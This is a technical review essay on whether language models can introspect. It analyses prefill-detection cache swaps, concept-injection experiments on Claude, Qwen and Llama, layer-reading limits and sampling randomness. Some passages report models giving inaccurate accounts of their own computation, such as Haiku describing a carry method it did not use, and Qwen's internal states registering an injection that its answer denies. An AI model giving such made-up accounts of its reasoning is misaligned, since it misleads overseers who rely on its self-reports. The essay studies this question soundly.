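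To test this, they split the swap's effect in two. At each layer, they computed attention's output with the original cache and with the swapped one, then split the difference into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a part at right angles to them. They could not split the cache itself because the swap changes keys and values, while the surprise directions belong to the hidden state.

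Adding back only the part along the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict the same as without the swap. Adding back only the rest reproduced the full effect. The signal that changes the verdict therefore lies outside the identified surprise and entropy directions.

The failure of the surprise part is more informative than the success of the rest, which covers most of the space and would be expected to carry the effect unless surprise were responsible. The test also depends on how completely the researchers had identified the directions that represent surprise. Llama could still compare the prompt with the answer and represent the answer's unlikeliness in other directions.

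### A word that Llama read or a plan that it formed

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the user-token states as storing Llama's intention. But the swapped-in states come from prompts that name the topic. The cache for "Describe haggis" contains information about haggis because the word is in the prompt, whether or not Llama has planned anything.

This gives a simpler explanation of both versions of the experiment. Suppose Llama has written about pizza. After the swap, the cache represents a user who asked about haggis, so the answer no longer fits the request, and "prefilled" is a reasonable verdict. If the answer begins with "Haggis is", the swap makes the request fit the answer, so there is no longer a reason to suspect a prefill. Someone who saw only the edited prompt and the answer could reach the same verdicts.

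Replacing the states at the cue word had the same weakness in the rhyme experiments. Researchers could test the newline instead in those experiments, but the Llama experiment doesn't yet have an equivalent test.

The cache can contain more than the words of the prompt. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) uses "prefill" in its engineering sense, for the stage at which a model processes a prompt and fills the cache. After a field in the prompt was changed, updating only that field's cached entries recovered almost none of the decision that corresponded to the new value. Recomputing the entries for the tokens that followed the field recovered all of it. The cache therefore stores conclusions that the model has drawn from the text, mostly at delimiters and similar tokens. A topic that Llama had chosen could be stored the same way, but from "Describe haggis", Llama need only conclude that the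 user wants to hear about haggis.

The verdicts without a swap are also inconclusive. "Think of a food" names no food, so when Llama flags "Haggis is" as a prefill, it can't rely on a conflict with a named topic. It might be comparing haggis with a food it had planned to discuss, but it could also work out afresh that haggis is an unusual choice for it, or notice that the opening sounds like a reply to a different question. In a published example without a prefill, Llama begins by saying which concept it has chosen to explain.

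A stricter experiment would swap the caches of two prompts that name no topic but lead Llama to different ones. For example, one wording of the request for a food might usually produce pizza and another sushi. If swapping their cached states made Llama disown its answer about pizza, the cause would have to be something Llama had computed, not a topic named in the prompt. The researchers would also have to check that the two wordings don't suggest different kinds of food.

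Another experiment could test Llama on unusual topics it chose itself. A model processes a prompt without any randomness, so the hidden states at the user's tokens are the same every time. They can encode a preference for pizza, but they can't record that Llama will sample sushi in one reply. If Llama judges its answers by a preference stored in those states, it should sometimes disown a rare topic that it chose without any prefill.

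The weakness also affects the Claude experiment, though less severely. Lindsey obtained the direction for "bread" from a prompt that contains the word. He argues that the direction could resemble an intention because it was recorded where Claude is about to talk about bread, but it could equally represent bread as a topic. A concept can be present without any plan to write it, as when Lindsey told Claude to think about one word while copying an unrelated sentence. However, the Claude conversation mentions bread only in the prefilled reply, so no request for bread enters the cache. The result shows that Claude checks the word against earlier states, but not whether it treats their content as something it was going to say or as something the sentence brought to mind.

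### Style and preferences as other clues

Models can also recognise prefills when nobody has altered their states. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for one of the options.

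Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the prefills that opposed its preference, depending on the kind of prefill. It never flagged unaltered text. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95 per cent of the prefills in which they had inserted the beginning of its reasoning.

Models also often returned to their usual choice without flagging the text as foreign. Across models and kinds of prefill, flagging and returning had almost no correlation (0.08). Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual choice.

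Neither clue requires a stored intention, because style is visible in the text and a model can work out its preference again from the question. Some clues were even more superficial, such as hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to certain messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them substantially changed the results.

These clues could explain why Llama detected some of its prefills before any swap, but they can't explain the effect of Lindsey's injection, which changed Claude's answer without changing the text.

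### Injections into Qwen's earlier states

In another group of experiments, researchers plant a concept in a model's hidden states and ask the model to report it. A model may correctly report that something happened, what it was, or why it happened, and still get the others wrong. In the original version, Lindsey asked Claude whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and the released models had essentially no false alarms. But the injection continued while Claude replied, so its answer did not have to depend on earlier states.

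Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed the user's first message and a fixed reply, then switched the injection off and asked Qwen whether it had detected anything. Qwen read the same text with and without the injection, so any difference in its answers had to come through the cached states.

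With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the researchers added a document that explained how transformers can read earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

The signal was stronger inside the network than in the output. After an injection, the probability of "yes" under the logit lens approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Qwen may therefore contain information about an injection even when it answers that it detected none. The researchers did not establish why the late layers suppress the signal.

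Qwen's states also contained information about which concept the researchers had planted. They used nine concepts, including love, death, truth, programming and bread, and asked Qwen to pick one from a numbered list. They varied the list's order, so a tendency to say the concept's name would not produce the right number. Under the best of 24 prompts, the mutual information between the planted and selected concepts reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). At layer 62, the readout identified programming 99.9 per cent of the time and death 89 per cent, but it never identified cats or bread.

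These results concern both whether a concept was injected and which one. They are good evidence that later positions can use a concept planted in earlier states. However, the concept was not Qwen's own plan, and the identification came from the logit lens at a late layer, not from the answers Qwen would have given.

Qwen also showed limited ability to identify what had been done to it, even when it could report that something was different. One version of the prompt falsely claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned Qwen's weights. With the explanatory document, Qwen distinguished injection from no injection with 84 per cent accuracy under this false description and 70 per cent under the true one.

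The choice of prompt also had large effects in other models. The same document raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 75 to 38 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B. This makes it hard to estimate how well a model can report its states in general, because a low score may be due to the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

Injections could also change answers just by making a model less certain. Qwen's answers to obvious questions hardly changed, but its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, they shifted more than its answer to the question about the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* extends the experiment to 14 open models and traces the shifts between "yes" and "no" to how confident a model already was in its answer. Such uncertainty could lead a model to answer "yes" without detecting the injection,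 although it would not help Qwen pick the right concept from a list.

### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can notice an injection without having access to its content. They repeated Lindsey's test of injected thoughts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But even at the best layers for naming the concept, Qwen named it correctly only 13.9 per cent of the time and Llama 12.9 per cent.

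The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, more of their mistakes would probably be close to it.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to affect naming without affecting detection. They replaced the model's "Ok." early in the conversation with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then use other clues to guess what it is.

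In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the right concept much less often. This supports their argument only in part, because at layers 20 to 40 stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, and their controls suggest that detection is most convincing at layers 20 to 35. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report that someone had injected a thought into a different model.

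Detection rates may depend heavily on the method. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successful detections in 400 trials on one of the two models. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies and kept only injection strengths at which detection reached 25 per cent at some layer. Those choices make sense for studying how detection works, but they make it look more frequent than it is.

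They also respond to the work on Qwen's cache. They accept that the cache preserves information about the concept, but argue that this doesn't show the model recognises the concept as injected. The information might influence the model's choice from a list just as any earlier text influences a later answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as the model reporting an intervention, not monitoring its own thoughts.

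The objection applies less well to the prefill test. Injecting the matching concept made Claude accept the word more often than injecting a random one did, so the content of the injection mattered. Because "bread" was already in the conversation, Claude only had to compare it with the earlier states and did not have to name the concept. A model might be able to make that comparison even if it could not retrieve the word without help. If so, asking a model "Did you mean this?" would give better answers than asking "What did you mean?"

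### Sensing irregularity in general

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect injections. Every trial in Lindsey's test of injected thoughts is either normal or altered by an injection, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would do as well as one that could tell that someone had changed its states.

They separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This makes the conversation strange without injecting anything into the hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had few false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair share of injections, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections.

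The researchers then had the models choose between an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with all three. A general sensitivity to irregularity would explain these results, although the researchers don't conclude that models lack any other ability.

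This suggests that a correct report that something happened may show only that the model's state was unusual, whatever the cause. The objection doesn't explain Qwen's choices among nine concepts, since a general sense that something is unusual contains no information about which concept caused it.

In the prefill tests, general irregularity can't explain Claude's result. Any injection into the sentence should make Claude's states irregular, but only the matching one made Claude noticeably more likely to accept the word. Irregularity could, however, explain Llama's verdicts, because swapping the cache makes a matching prompt and answer inconsistent in one version of the experiment and makes an inconsistent pair match in the other. Llama might answer "prefilled" whenever the parts of a conversation don't fit together. To check this, researchers could replace the open prompt with the specific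 one in plain text, above the same answer, and compare the verdicts with those after a swap.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection. The model would need a representation about its own states, such as "I was planning to say bread", and not just a state that influences its answer. Their example is a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state exceeds a threshold. The program's reports could be reliable, but it would not represent its states as its own.

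None of the prefill experiments meets this condition, and Lindsey acknowledges not having demonstrated such representations directly. But a model could use an earlier plan without meeting the condition. An attention head that compares the word in the reply with an earlier prediction would give later positions access to that prediction, even if nothing in the network represented the prediction as the model's own intention.

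## At which layers these states sit, and what a true account of a token would need

Whether a model can explain an earlier token depends partly on where that token's cause was and whether later positions read it. The table compares the main cases. Depth is the layer's place in the stack, so 50 per cent means halfway up.

| Case | Position | Depth | Present | Causes the text | Readable | Shown to be read later |
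|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next few tokens of ordinary text, GPT-J-6B | last token so far | 50% | yes | not tested | yes | only after a transplant |
| Planned rhyme, Claude 3.5 Haiku | newline | not given | yes | yes | yes | yes, to write the line |
| Planned rhyme, Gemma 3 27B | newline | 53% | yes | yes | yes | yes, to write the line |
| Rhyme, Llama 3 70B | newline | all layers | yes | no | yes | no |
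| Noun behind "an", Qwen3-14B | "is" | not given | yes | yes | yes | not tested |
| Sound behind "a" or "an", Llama 3.3 70B | token before the article | 98% | yes | yes | by two layers only | not tested |
| Third move, Leela | the move's target square | 73% | yes | yes | within one pass | yes, in the same pass |
| Unused route, small graph model | whole prompt | 8–92% | yes | not tested | yes | not tested |
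| Spread of answers, Llama 3.2 3B | each token of the answer | 29% | yes | not tested | yes | not tested |
| Injected word, Claude Opus 4.1 | sentence before the reply | just over 50% | planted | no | yes | yes, to judge the reply |
| Swapped topic, Llama 3.1 70B | user's prompt | all layers | planted | no | yes | yes, to judge the reply |
| Injected concept, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | first message and reply | 33–66% | planted | no | yes | yes, to answer a question |

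No experiment in the table traces one state both to the token it caused and to the model's explanation of that token. In the experiments on rhymes and articles, researchers changed a state and saw the text change, but they never asked the model about the text. In those on planted words and topics, they did ask, but the states they changed had not produced the text, because the researchers had supplied the words themselves or made the swap after the reply was finished.

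Most of the states researchers have located lie between about a third and three-quarters of the way up the model's layers. This is partly because researchers usually report the layer where an intervention works best, and because a test that measures effects on later positions can't detect anything in the top layer's output.

### Which layers later positions use

Later positions can read all states below the top layer's output, but they may ignore many of them. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this by disturbing the states of all tokens before the current one. They used open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and four tasks: naming capitals, single-digit arithmetic, questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles.

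In one test, the researchers replaced the earlier tokens' states after a chosen layer with random vectors of the same magnitude. On the capitals task, the models answered as well as usual when this layer was in the top 30 per cent of the stack, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when it was much lower. In another test, the researchers froze the earlier tokens' states after the chosen layer, so that all higher layers read those same states. The models could do without processing the earlier tokens in the top half of the layers.

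In a third test, they asked the models for the capital of Italy and replaced the states at "Italy" with those from "France". The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was in roughly the lower two-thirds of the layers. They still answered "Rome" when it was higher up, so by that depth the information needed for the answer had already reached the last position.

The boundary depends on the task and the model. In arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10 per cent of layers, and Mistral 7B needed almost the full processing of earlier tokens to answer questions about a passage. Answering a question about the reasons for an earlier word might also require higher layers than answering one about a capital city, but nobody has run these tests on questions about the reasons for a word.

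Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, obtained a similar result in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the lower half had large effects, while skipping one in the upper half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. Yet for predictions at the positions where layers were skipped, the upper layers mattered about as much as the lower ones. They conclude that the upper half mainly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens reuse.

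The layer-skipping experiment used only ten mathematics problems, but its small values are more convincing because they record the largest effect found. Skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds and leaves the rest of the state in place, so the experiment doesn't rule out that later positions read upper-layer states for information that lower layers put there. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz test that possibility more directly by using random vectors, which destroy everything in the state.

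These results suggest that later positions are more likely to use some of the states in the table than others. The rhyme at Gemma's newline is about halfway up the model, where later positions do use states from earlier positions. The sound that selects "a" or "an" in Llama 3.3 70B is at layer 78 of 80, where such use is mostly absent. That layer may still be an exception, since Csordás and colleagues found that a few layers near the top of a closely related model affect later tokens.

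Ustaomeroglu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained an 8-layer model on web text and divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens. For each layer and block, they measured the mutual information between the block's states and the top-layer state that determined a coming token. It was highest in the last layers and the most recent block, for both the next token and the one after it. Most of that block's information about the next token came from its final position.

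But mutual information between states at two positions can be high even if the later position doesn't read the earlier state. The top state at one position determines the probabilities for the next token, and that token influences the following states. The top states at the two positions will therefore share information even though attention can't connect them. Upper layers can thus be the most informative about what comes next and still be the least used by later positions.

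### Results that arrive too late

Even a state that later positions read may arrive too late to be useful. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. To see when the model identified Lennon, they copied states from "Imagine" into another prompt that led the model to describe whatever entity each state represented.

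In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model got the whole question right, and at layer 12 when it got the question wrong. Blocking attention and other tests showed that important information first reached the last position at about layer 10 in successful cases and layer 7 in failures. In the failures, information therefore tended to start reaching the last position before the intermediate answer had appeared. These are averages over different questions, so they don't show that this happened in any particular question.

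The researchers then copied late states into earlier layers at the same position, which gives the model more layers to work with. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of failures, depending on the model and the position. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also offers a different explanation, that the copied state makes the model more likely to recall the second fact at all. The corrections alone therefore don't prove that lateness caused the failures.

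Explaining a word also takes several steps. The model has to find the cause of the word, relate it to the question and put it into words. If a later position first reads the cause near the top of the stack, few layers remain for the other steps.

### Where reportable concepts sit

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence on which hidden states a model can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a state would affect the probability of each word at the current position or later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. It therefore finds concepts in a state that the model could put into words, even if it isn't about to.

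In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way up, it showed concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. In the last layers, it mainly showed the next token. For example, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in a range of layers, but at the top it showed only the rest of the word.

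Lindsey found a similar pattern by another method. He asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their states matched the direction for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what they wrote.

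Later positions can't read the final layer's output under the reading rule, so in these examples they would lose little of the silent content. They would lose more of the final steps in choosing between two likely tokens, because much of that choice happens in the last layers. A model should therefore be better able to report what it was considering than why it chose one word over another that was almost as likely.

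The lens also revealed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night,", it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which Claude ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is a single example, and the researchers didn't ask Claude about its plan, but it shows that a plan can take the form Claude uses for reports.

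Most of a state's content doesn't take this form. The researchers split the direction for a concept into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. The captured part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the direction's variance. They then repeated the kind of swap that had changed Claude's chosen sport from soccer to rugby. When they swapped only the captured part, the new item reached Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

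Claude can also write from one representation and report from another. When it read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A report can therefore depend on a state that did not influence the writing it describes.

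The timing of the question matters too. When the researchers asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When they asked before the passage which part of speech would come next, the lens showed it at three positions in the same text. A user asks why a model chose a word only after the model has written it, and causal attention prevents the question from changing earlier states. If the cause wasn't in a reportable form when the model wrote the word, a later position would have to read it in its original form and convert it.

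### How architecture changes what later positions can read

Some models save memory with sliding-window attention, in which each position reads only the most recent W positions. Mistral 7B uses it in every layer. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats three layers with a window of 2,048 tokens followed by one layer with full attention. If a user asks Glimmer about a word it wrote 5,000 tokens ago, only one layer in four can directly read the states at that word's position. Layer 4 can read layer 3's output there, layer 8 can read layer 7's, and so on. Because each layer adds to the state it receives, the full-attention layers may still have access to much of what the layers in between computed.

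In Mistral, information from outside the window can reach a later position only through intermediate ones. DeLise and Cromelin calculate that it can travel at most L(W − 1) positions, where L is the number of layers and W the window size. In a harder version of their secret-code test, with a window of 512, the code lay ten positions outside the window. Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 96 per cent of trials, Mistral in 89 and Llama 3.1 8B in 56, while two small Qwen models were near chance. However, the prompt had identified the code as something to remember, and a model is probably less likely to pass on why it preferred one word to another.

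Other designs save memory by letting upper layers reuse the keys and values of a lower layer. Suppose a model has 60 layers and the top 20 reuse those of layer 40. Layer 40 computes its keys and values from layer 39's output, so later positions can't read anything computed above layer 39. They could still read a state at the depth of Gemma's planned rhyme, but not one at the depth of the sound that selects the article in Llama. The freezing test of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz resembles this design, because it also makes all upper layers read the same lower states. Their results suggest that such a model would lose little on many tasks, but it could never recover the steps of an earlier decision that were computed above layer 39.

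A third group of designs sends information back down. Tirosh and colleagues trained models that pass on the next token's probabilities along with the sampled token. Their design, the Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT), keeps the 1,024 most likely tokens, flattens their probabilities somewhat, and uses them as weights to average the tokens' vectors. If the model samples "butter" when "cheese" was also likely, the next position receives some information about both. Averaging mixes the options, so the model can't necessarily recover the exact probabilities.

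The feedback helps with tasks that require many dependent steps. In one test, two-layer models had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary transformer was at chance from 12 steps onwards, even with eight times as much training, while LIFT solved every sequence length up to 12. The largest LIFT language model has about a billion parameters, and the researchers didn't ask any of the LIFT language models to explain earlier choices. LIFT can also process a prompt without this feedback, so text prefilled by someone else could lack a signal that accompanied the model's own words.

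### Whether a model can inspect its past computation at all

Some people argue that a language model can't inspect its past computation even in principle. On this view, each new token comes from a fresh pass over the text, so the model knows no more about why it wrote an earlier word than any other reader does. Others reply that the cache gives each pass access to results from earlier positions at almost every layer. They also point to the number of routes information can take, which under the reading rule is 92,378 between one state and another that is ten layers higher and ten positions later.

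The reply is right about the architecture, except for the final state at each position. But the number of routes shows only that information could get through, not that the model has learned to use it for explanations. The routes also all lead upwards, so they can't carry the result to a lower layer that needs it.

A more careful version of the sceptical argument is that the cache contains nothing that the text and the weights don't already determine. Software could delete the cache after every token and rebuild it from the text, and the model would behave the same apart from rounding errors. This is true, but rebuilding the cache repeats the earlier computation, including any plan at the newline, and later positions can then read that plan again. A different model given the same text would compute different states.

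The hidden states before a word depend on the preceding text, so they are the same whether someone prefilled "bread" or Claude sampled it. They can show that "bread" was unlikely, which is useful evidence of a prefill, but they don't record who wrote it.

When an experiment alters a state, the text alone no longer determines the cache. For example, if researchers inject a concept while the model reads a sentence, the cache contains effects of the injection that a cache rebuilt from the text would lack.

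### What a true account requires

Suppose a user asks Haiku why it ended its line with "rabbit". For the answer to be true because Haiku consulted the actual cause, four conditions have to hold:

1. The cause was in a state that later positions can read, and its keys and values are still in the cache.
2. An attention head at a later position retrieves it, at a layer that leaves room for the remaining steps.
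3. The model connects what it retrieves with the right token.
4. The model puts it into words correctly.

Haiku's rhyme meets the first condition, and attention heads retrieve it while Haiku writes the line. It is unknown whether any head retrieves it to produce an explanation. The prefill experiment with Opus 4.1 is evidence that heads can retrieve earlier states to judge a word, but accepting or disowning a word requires less than giving a reason for it.

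The third condition is easy to overlook. A question about "rabbit" repeats the word, so attention can find where Haiku wrote it. But the plan was at the newline, several positions earlier, and Haiku made the final prediction at "starving". A head that attended only to "rabbit" would read states computed after the choice. Models can also report a concept without linking it to any particular word, as Qwen did when it picked the injected concept from a list.

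The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. The planned word "rabbit" is easy to name, but many causes are not, such as a slight preference for short words or a feature that responds to a certain pattern of line endings. The model also has to present what it retrieved as the cause of the token. If it retrieved "rabbit" but said it had been thinking about animals in general, the account would be false.

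Lindsey's criteria for introspection overlap with these four conditions. A description must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not pass through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the state as its own. A model that calls itself a transformer may be accurate even if its description doesn't depend on its states, because training could have taught it to say so regardless of what they contained. The four conditions are narrower in one respect, because they require the cause of a particular token, not just a correct statement about a state.

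### Retrieving a reason or working it out again

As with "rabbit" and "an", a model can also infer a good reason for a token from the text, without using the earlier hidden state that caused it. Its answer would then be correct because the text supports it, as an outside reader's guess could be.

Showing that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do doesn't settle which of the two it has done. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models predict their own behaviour without reasoning in writing first. In one task, a model named the word that would appear at a given position in its answer, up to the tenth. In another, it predicted which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after reasoning about it. Averaged over their tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

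This is a real advantage, but it doesn't require any record of past computation. A model that works out from scratch what it would say uses the weights that will produce the answer, so it will tend to reach the same result. Naphade and colleagues call this ability policy introspection, because it concerns only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. They distinguish it from mechanistic introspection, which concerns the parameters and activations behind the outputs and which they leave for future work to test. Explaining a token by its actual cause is mechanistic introspection.

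To separate retrieval from recomputation, researchers have to change the cached state and leave the text alone. Changing the text changes the evidence for both, and a correct answer doesn't distinguish them because both usually lead to the same reason. Suppose the original state and the text both point to reason A, and researchers edit the state so that it points to B. A model that retrieves its reason should then give B, while one that works it out from the text should still give A.

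In this test, the intervention has to end before the question begins, as it did in the experiment on Qwen's cache, so that it can't directly influence the answer. The edit could also change how the model rereads the text. If "green" at the newline makes a poem seem to be about meadows, the model may mention green without having read any plan. Researchers should also ask what the poem is about, and check that this answer changes less than the explanation does.

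The edited state must also have been a cause of the word. Researchers could test this by making the same edit in two runs. In the first, they would let the model write freely and see whether the word changed. In the second, they would keep the original text and see whether the explanation changed. If both changed as expected from the edit, the explanation would depend on a state that can also produce the word. None of the cases in the table shows this link.

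### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a model's account of its own method was wrong. Asked for the sum of 36 and 59, Haiku answered 95. Its attribution graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and only 95 fits both this and the estimate.

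The researchers have further evidence that the table feature does what its label describes. The feature is also active in a list of academic references, where Haiku adds a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction for the year of publication changed from 1995 to 1998.

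When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the method children learn at school, which was to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph contains no step that carries a 1, and Haiku's account leaves out the estimate of the sum's size. The part about 6 and 9 is close to what Haiku did, but anyone who knew the school method would have said the same.

The first of the four conditions holds for much of this computation. The table feature and the estimates feed into other features, so at least part of the cause was below the top layer, and the numbers had only just entered the cache. The failure must have come later, but the researchers traced only how Haiku produced "95", not how it produced the explanation. Haiku may have retrieved nothing about its method, or it may have retrieved something it couldn't put into words.

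The second possibility is plausible because steps such as "ends in 5" or "roughly 92" don't correspond to single words the way an intermediate result does. In the study of reportable concepts, Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not describe how it obtained them.

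Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because correct sums reduced its errors. Neither process required the explanation to match the method. To test whether Haiku used any information about its method, researchers could disrupt the table feature's cached effects, keep "95" in the text, and ask again. If Haiku still described carrying the 1, its explanation probably came from the text and its general knowledge.

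### What the random draw adds

Even a model with perfect access to its earlier states couldn't fully explain some words, because sampling adds something that no state contains. The software first turns the model's score z(w) for each token w into a probability,

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to pick a token.

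Suppose that after "Bread and" the probability is 48 per cent for "butter", 47 for "cheese" and 5 for everything else. The software might draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pick "butter" if it is below 0.48 and "cheese" if it is between 0.48 and 0.95. A draw of 0.31 would give "butter", and 0.60 would give "cheese". The hidden states up to that point are the same in both cases, and the random number never enters the network, so no earlier state can explain the difference.

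The states can explain why the model produced "butter" rather than "gravel", because they made "butter" far more likely, but they can't explain why it produced "butter" rather than "cheese". The true explanation there is that both were about equally likely and random sampling picked "butter". If the model's answer cites a preference for the creaminess of butter, that reason is made up, even if everything else the answer says about the states is correct. To give the true answer, the model would need information about how close the options were. In an ordinary transformer, later positions can't read the exact probabilities, although lower layers may contain an approximate version. LIFT would pass on more of this information, but not the random number used to pick the token.

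If the software always takes the most likely token, the model's computation fully determines the choice. But if the last layers reversed an earlier preference, as Leela's sometimes did, a later position could read the lower states and produce a sincere report of preferring a word that was not chosen.

The random draw that picks a token matters less for explaining the tokens after it. In the question about an actress, GPT-3.5 could truthfully explain that it answered "Mia Sara" because it had already written "Mia". If a random draw had picked "Mia" over "Robin", GPT-3.5 could not explain why "Mia" was picked.

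### Training models to report their own causes

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate explanations, researchers could train for them directly. They would need cases where they know the true cause, which they can create by planting a cause themselves. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for attributes. The models could then report these weights without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

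This is good evidence that models can learn to describe something that influences their choices. But the weights were lasting preferences stored in the models' parameters during training, so a model could report them without reading the states from a particular earlier decision. If a random draw or an unusual context had led it to choose against its preference, the same report would have been wrong about that choice.

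Naphade and colleagues found that a simple kind of self-report can appear without training on reports. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be one of 50 arbitrary labels. The model became better at predicting the right label when asked what its first or second word was likely to be, although it had never seen such a question in training. They suggest that the model learned to associate each prompt with its label and reused that association. This would be another way to predict an output without inspecting the computation that produces it.

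It is also unclear how much such training shows about a model's access to itself. Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models fine-tuned on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no further advantage when a model predicted itself.

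Training on explanations can also change the behaviour that the explanations describe. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the original situations even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its hidden states, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. A model trained to give a reason may therefore start acting on it. Researchers would need to compare the causes of the model's behaviour before and after training to know whether it had learned to describe the original causes.

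To train a model to explain particular tokens, researchers could use the paired edits described above. They would change a cached state known to influence a word, keep the text fixed, and reward the model for reporting the changed cause. The model could not succeed by rereading the text alone, because the text would be the same for every planted cause. Researchers would then have to test whether the skill carried over to causes they had not planted, such as the two paths used to compute 36 + 59.
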